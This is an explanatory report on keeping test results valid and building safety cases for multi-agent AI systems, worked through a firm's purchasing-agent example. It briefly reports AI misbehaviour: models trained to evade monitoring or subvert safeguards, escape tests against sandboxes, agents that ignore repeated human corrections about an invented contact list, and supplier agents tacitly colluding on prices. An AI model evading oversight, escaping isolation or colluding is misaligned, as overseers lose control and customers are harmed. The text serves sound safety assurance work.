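A model update can change how an agent responds to the same message. Even a test shortly before release may use a different version from the one customers receive. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR tested an early version of the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released one. The test would then overestimate the released model's ability in this area, which is the safer error, but a later version could just as easily be more capable than the one tested.

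Memory can change an agent's behaviour even if its model stays the same, as it did in the naming game. A purchasing agent tested with an empty memory at the start of each simulated day may behave differently in deployment, once it has six months of notes about suppliers. Some of those notes may be out of date, and others may record mistakes as facts.

New participants can invalidate a result about a group even if the original members don't change. A majority vote among five agents can withstand two dishonest members. If one of them creates two more dishonest agents that can vote, four of the seven votes are dishonest. A test with fixed membership can't reveal this, so a claim that a group tolerates a certain share of dishonest members also needs rules about who can join and vote.

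### Replacing one purchasing agent's model

Suppose the three purchasing agents, A, B and C, can message one another, and each has a spending cap of 400. On busy days, which are 2% of all days, A and B each spend 400 and tell C, which then spends at most 200. On other days, A and B together spend at most 600, so C can't push the total above 1,000. The firm has tested each agent alone and then run the group for 3,000 days without a breach.

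The firm now replaces the model in C. The new model passes all of C's own tests and never exceeds its cap. But on one busy day in ten, it overlooks the other agents' messages and spends 400, which brings the firm's total to 1,200. Busy days are 2% of all days, so this happens on 1 day in 500, twice the rate the group test seemed to rule out. The group test no longer applies, because it measured how A and B worked with the old C.

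The tests of A and B alone are still valid because neither agent has changed, so each responds as before to the same stock levels, prices and messages. However, those tests covered only certain kinds of message. If the new C starts urging the other agents to buy more, A and B may receive messages that no test included. The firm can compare C's new messages with those in the earlier tests, and retest A and B only if the differences could affect how A and B act.

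The firm doesn't have to repeat all 3,000 days of the group test either. Only about 60 of them were busy, and 60 busy days without a breach support a breach rate below about 5% of busy days, or 0.1% of all days. If the firm simulates 300 busy days and sees no breach, the bound falls to 1% of busy days, or 0.02% of all days, with a tenth of the work. With the faulty new model, even 60 busy days would have a 99.8% chance of revealing at least one breach. The firm should still include some ordinary days, in case the new C's messages lead A and B to spend more on those days.

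If a single program enforced the firm's total, replacing C's model would not affect the guarantee. The firm would only have to retest whether the group still buys what it needs.

### Keeping results current

A test result doesn't have to last for ever if the firm knows when to renew it. A realistic simulation can cover many situations before release, and a monitored pilot, one of the stages that Reid and colleagues recommend, can reveal where the simulation was wrong. After that, the firm can retest whenever something relevant changes. Mirto and colleagues propose deciding in advance which changes invalidate a claim, which warning signs to watch for and how much to retest. For the purchasing agents, such a plan might include these entries:

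| Change | What to retest | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| One agent gets a new model | That agent and the group | Tests of the other agents, if the messages they receive are still of the tested kinds |
| An agent's memory outgrows the tested size | That agent, with a copy of its real memory, and the group | Tests of the other agents, on the same condition |
| A fourth agent joins | The new agent and the group | Tests of the original three, on the same condition |
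| A supplier changes how it quotes prices | Every agent that reads those prices, and the group | Tests that involve only other suppliers |

A plan like this is usually better than retesting on fixed dates. With monthly tests, a change the day after a test could go unnoticed for weeks, while many other tests would needlessly repeat earlier work. Regulators already expect similar planning in other areas, such as AI-enabled medical devices, where the US Food and Drug Administration has issued guidance on planning for changes. But Mirto and colleagues note that nobody has yet worked out how technical tests should support such plans for AI agents.

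Realistic tests carry their own risk. After laboratories disclosed misconfigured evaluations in July 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

The plan also fails if the firm doesn't learn of a change. A vendor may update a model without notice, or a tool may start reporting the same quantities in different units. The firm can ask for a fixed version of the model and run the same few simulated days every night to look for unexpected differences. It can also watch for near misses in real use, such as days when spending passes 900.

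Suppose near misses normally happen on 5% of days, but after an unannounced change they happen on 15% of days and the firm overspends on 1%. Over the next 60 days, the firm should expect about nine near misses instead of three. If nothing had changed and days were independent, the chance of nine or more would be about 0.3%. The firm has about a 55% chance of not overspending in those 60 days, so it has a reasonable chance of noticing the change from the near misses before it first overspends.

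## Combining partial evidence in a safety case

No single result shows that the purchasing system is safe enough to run. A proof about a spending limit doesn't show that the agents buy what the firm needs, and a group test can miss a payment that bypasses the ledger. Before letting the agents order without approval, the firm has to combine such results into one argument, which engineers call a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), companies in healthcare, nuclear power and the car industry use safety cases to show regulators that they meet certification standards.

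### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the firm never spends more than 1,000 a day". Evidence is a proof, a test result or a record. The argument is the reasoning by which evidence supports a claim, or by which several smaller claims together establish a larger one. Engineers often draw these as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and the evidence at the bottom.

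Suppose the firm now uses the shared ledger, which releases an order only if the day's total stays within 1,000. Its main claim is that for the next three months the agents can order without approval, never spend more than 1,000 in a day and leave the firm short of essential stock on fewer than 1% of days. The case could rest on five smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
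|---|---|---|
| If every order goes through a working ledger and suppliers charge the recorded prices, spending stays within 1,000 | A proof from the ledger's contract | The ledger and the bank end the day at different times |
| The ledger works, suppliers charge the recorded prices, and the agents have no other way to pay | The monitor's records, invoices and a check of the agents' accounts | A company card that nobody listed |
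| Shortages happen on fewer than 1% of days | A group test of 300 days without a shortage | Real suppliers deliver later than simulated ones |
| No other serious hazard remains | A hazard analysis that an outsider has reviewed | A supplier missing from the diagram |
| These results stay valid for three months | A plan for retesting after changes | A vendor updates a model without notice |

The proof shows that a working ledger is enough to enforce the limit, and the monitor's records show that the firm's ledger works. Both would still be true if the ledger blocked every order, so the firm also needs the group test. The hazard analysis gives reason to think overspending and shortages are the harms that matter. Methods that each cover part of the problem can therefore support one conclusion, if the argument that joins them is right.

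The evidence also has to match the claim. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* cites a benchmark on which sixteen popular agents scored 68.4% for the safety of what they wrote but 30.4% for the safety of what they did. A developer who used the higher figure to support a claim about an agent's actions would overstate how safe those actions are.

### How doubt adds up

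The main claim needs all five smaller claims to be true. If the firm is 95% confident in each, its 5% doubts add up in the worst case, as the purchasing agents' failure rates did:

confidence in all five ≥ 1 − 5 × 0.05 = 0.75

If the claims are independent, the confidence that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. It could be as high as 95%, but only if a single problem would make all five false together. To guarantee 95% overall, however the claims depend on each other, the firm would need 99% confidence in each one. With twenty claims at 95% each, the guaranteed minimum falls to zero, and the confidence is about 36% if the claims are independent.

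A developer could make these figures look better by merging the five claims into one vague claim and calling it 95% certain, but this would only hide the doubts from reviewers. Even if all five claims are true, they might not establish the main one. If there is a 5% chance of this, the guaranteed confidence falls from 75% to 70%.

These percentages mean different things. The group test's 95% describes the method, because a system with shortages on 1% of days or more would pass 300 independent days at most about 5% of the time. A reviewer's 95% confidence in the hazard analysis is a personal judgement, and nobody knows how often such judgements are right. The total is therefore more useful for deciding where to work next than as a measure of safety. If the firm has 10% doubt about the hazard analysis, reducing its doubt about the proof from 0.1% to 0.01% barely changes the total.

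Two lines of evidence for the same claim can leave less doubt than one. To check that the agents have no other way to pay, the firm could inspect their accounts and compare a month of bank statements with the ledger. Suppose each check has a 10% chance of missing another way to pay if one exists. If the misses are independent, the chance that both checks miss it is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the bank comparison misses it half the time when the inspection does, the chance is 5%. If both checks start from the same incomplete list of accounts, both will miss a forgotten company card, and the chance stays at 10%. Asking suppliers for their invoices would help more, because it doesn't depend on the list.

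Agents can create this kind of false agreement. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a public experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent referred to a contact list that didn't exist, and another created an empty file whose name implied that it should hold 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as evidence that someone had recently corrupted a real list. They kept trying to recover it, although people repeatedly told them that it had never existed. An investigator who counted the agents' reports would have found many that agreed, but they all depended on the same invented list.

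### Cases that developers and institutes are building

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

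Among other measures, the guidelines would have developers hide a model's written reasoning from the programs that grade it, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade monitoring, and keep transcripts where nobody can alter them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement-learning training, not internal or external deployment. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that several senior managers would review each case and that any of them could veto the run. A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

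OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review at each stage from research to public release. OpenAI relies on several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. As with the two checks on payments, this works only to the extent that the layers fail independently. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI no longer relies on sandboxing alone. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape or to contact agents from which they should be isolated. These tests provide evidence about whether a group of agents can be kept isolated, but not about what connected agents would do.

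OpenAI has also asked four outside organisations to assess parts of its work. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that Apollo Research will examine:

- Training did not reward models for subverting safeguards.
- Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

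The strength of the evidence for the other claims depends on the claim about detectability. If a model could plan subversion without leaving detectable reasoning, clean tests and records would be much weaker evidence that it had not done so. Adding or multiplying four separate confidence figures would ignore this dependence. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot request the removal of a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

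Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines a safety case as applying to one particular training or deployment context. It argued that capability tests were enough for earlier models, which could not cause certain severe harms such as an irreversible loss of human control. A more capable model needs a different argument, because its developer can no longer say that it is unable to cause such harm. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, see safety cases as a way to carry out the plans in companies' safety frameworks.

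The institute and its partners have sketched safety cases for particular risks. One, written with Redwood Research, covers the risk that a model used inside a company might leak sensitive data. Its evidence comes from an exercise in which one team tries to get past another team's safeguards. A second sketch sets out the argument that a model lacks the ability to help with serious cyberattacks. Each of these sketches covers a model and its safeguards, not a group of deployed agents with different owners. In the research that Mirto and colleagues reviewed, work on regulation relied mainly on assurance cases (a broader term that includes safety cases), while work on groups of agents relied mainly on benchmarks. The people who build such cases and the people who test agent groups seem to have had little contact so far.

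### Bias and unstated assumptions

A team that sets out to show its system is safe may look mainly for evidence that it is. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* warns that this goal can reward motivated reasoning over objective assessment. Other fields face the same problem. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people involved assumed an aircraft with a 30-year record was safe anyway.

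One remedy is to pay someone to argue against the safety case. OpenAI's guidelines include written dissents, in which staff consider in advance how a run might go wrong. The three managers' vetoes also help, but managers facing the same launch date may make the same mistake. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi proposes giving vetoes to the board and technical staff as well, so that the decision doesn't rest with one level of management.

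Joshua Clymer, who has worked on safety cases, expects most of their value to come from clearer thinking among researchers. For example, he says, people who try to write a case run into the problem of faults that are too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in deployment. The people writing a case can benefit in this way even if no one accepts its final percentage, as long as they are willing to act on what they find.

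Unstated assumptions are harder to deal with, because a diagram shows only what its authors thought to include. For instance, Mylius's hazard analysis of a published safety argument found causes of harm that were missing from the argument. A list may also look complete but omit a failure that nobody imagined. The OpenAI guidelines call for a complete account of residual risk, but thezvi worries about relying on lists and doubts that following all the guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

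When all harmful actions pass through one point, as payments do, a developer can partly avoid this by limiting what the system can do rather than listing the reasons it might misbehave. It is easier for the firm to check that every payment goes through the ledger than to check that a list of possible motives is complete.

Reviewers can also look for "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence. *LLMs as Judges* reports that researchers already use language models to generate assurance cases and defeaters, but that reviews are still mostly manual. It proposes using language models to help with reviews too, with a person involved. But a model that reviews a case it drafted may overlook its own mistakes.

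### When agents belong to different organisations

The firm can make its case alone only while it controls the whole system. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, the full report that the department summarised, sort deployments by the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common:

| Governance | Purchasing example | What the firm can do alone | What needs other parties |
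|---|---|---|---|
| Singular: one organisation governs every agent | The firm's three agents share a ledger | Require messages in a fixed format, vary the models, check the group's output and restore an earlier state | Little beyond the model vendor's cooperation |
| Federated: several organisations accept shared rules | The agents buy in a marketplace where suppliers' agents set prices | Restrict and monitor its own agents | Common identities, shared monitoring data and a way to halt suspicious trading |
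| Open: no authority covers all the agents | The agents deal with unknown sellers on the internet | Narrow its agents' goals, tools and permissions | Public identity registers, reputation systems and widely adopted standards |

A firm may wrongly think it is in the first row. If a supplier replaces a salesperson with an agent, the firm's system now includes an agent the firm does not govern, even though nothing inside the firm has changed. A hazard analysis that assumes the supplier is a person who answers at human speed would then be out of date.

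Controls also differ in purpose. Prevention controls stop a failure from starting, and recovery controls limit the harm once it has started. Assurance activities check that those controls work, and all of these depend on foundational controls, such as identities and logs. A firm in a marketplace can usually prevent its own agents from overspending, but it can't test another company's logging or stop that company's agents. The firm has to treat the other company's guarantees as assumptions in its safety case and support them with evidence, such as test reports or a right to audit.

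The firm can still support the claim that it spends at most 1,000 a day, because its own ledger enforces the limit whatever the sellers do. But it can't show alone that it pays competitive prices, because two suppliers' agents may learn to match each other's price rises without exchanging a message, and the firm sees only the prices they quote. The department's summary suggests having marketplace participants share monitoring data, so that someone can check all the agents for synchronised price changes and halt trading if any appear.

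In open environments, the evidence itself may be unreliable. One seller can create many identities that vouch for one another, and the firm's agents may mistake this for a good reputation. Controls include limiting each person to one root credential and linking every agent to the person or organisation behind it. No single buyer can impose these controls on everyone else, and the infrastructure for them is not yet widely established. The firm can restrict its agents to a few known sellers, which makes the safety case easier to establish but gives up much of the benefit of an open market.

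### What the law assesses

Legal duties attach to different things, which affects whose evidence anyone has to examine:

| What is assessed | Example | Who is responsible | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model's provider | The tools, limits and other agents that a customer adds |
| A deployed system | The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring | Mainly the system's provider, with some duties for the organisation using it | Agents that other organisations connect later |
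| A developer's practices | California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Large developers of frontier models | How customers combine the developer's models |

Companies may meet several of these duties with one process. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers frontier models under the California law and general-purpose models with systemic risk under the EU Act. It applies to models OpenAI has deployed externally and to some internal uses where a model might circumvent oversight. A customer who connects three such models to a budget still has to show that the combination is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise leaves out downstream developers, who build products on frontier models.

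A newer proposal from OpenAI's leaders also starts from the model. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a set capability limit. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Several models could each stay below such a limit and still fail together, as the purchasing agents did with their separate caps. The proposal does not specify how the limits would be enforced or what role governments would have.

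If one company sells a group of agents as a single product, the group could probably count as one system under the EU Act, with that company as its provider. A group that forms on the open internet has no such provider. Each organisation may have duties for its own model or agent, but none of these rules makes anyone responsible for a safety case for the whole group.

Shared responsibility can work without a single owner. The department's summary compares federated governance to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems. The flight is routine because both countries work within a shared framework. Agents that meet on the open internet have no comparable framework yet.
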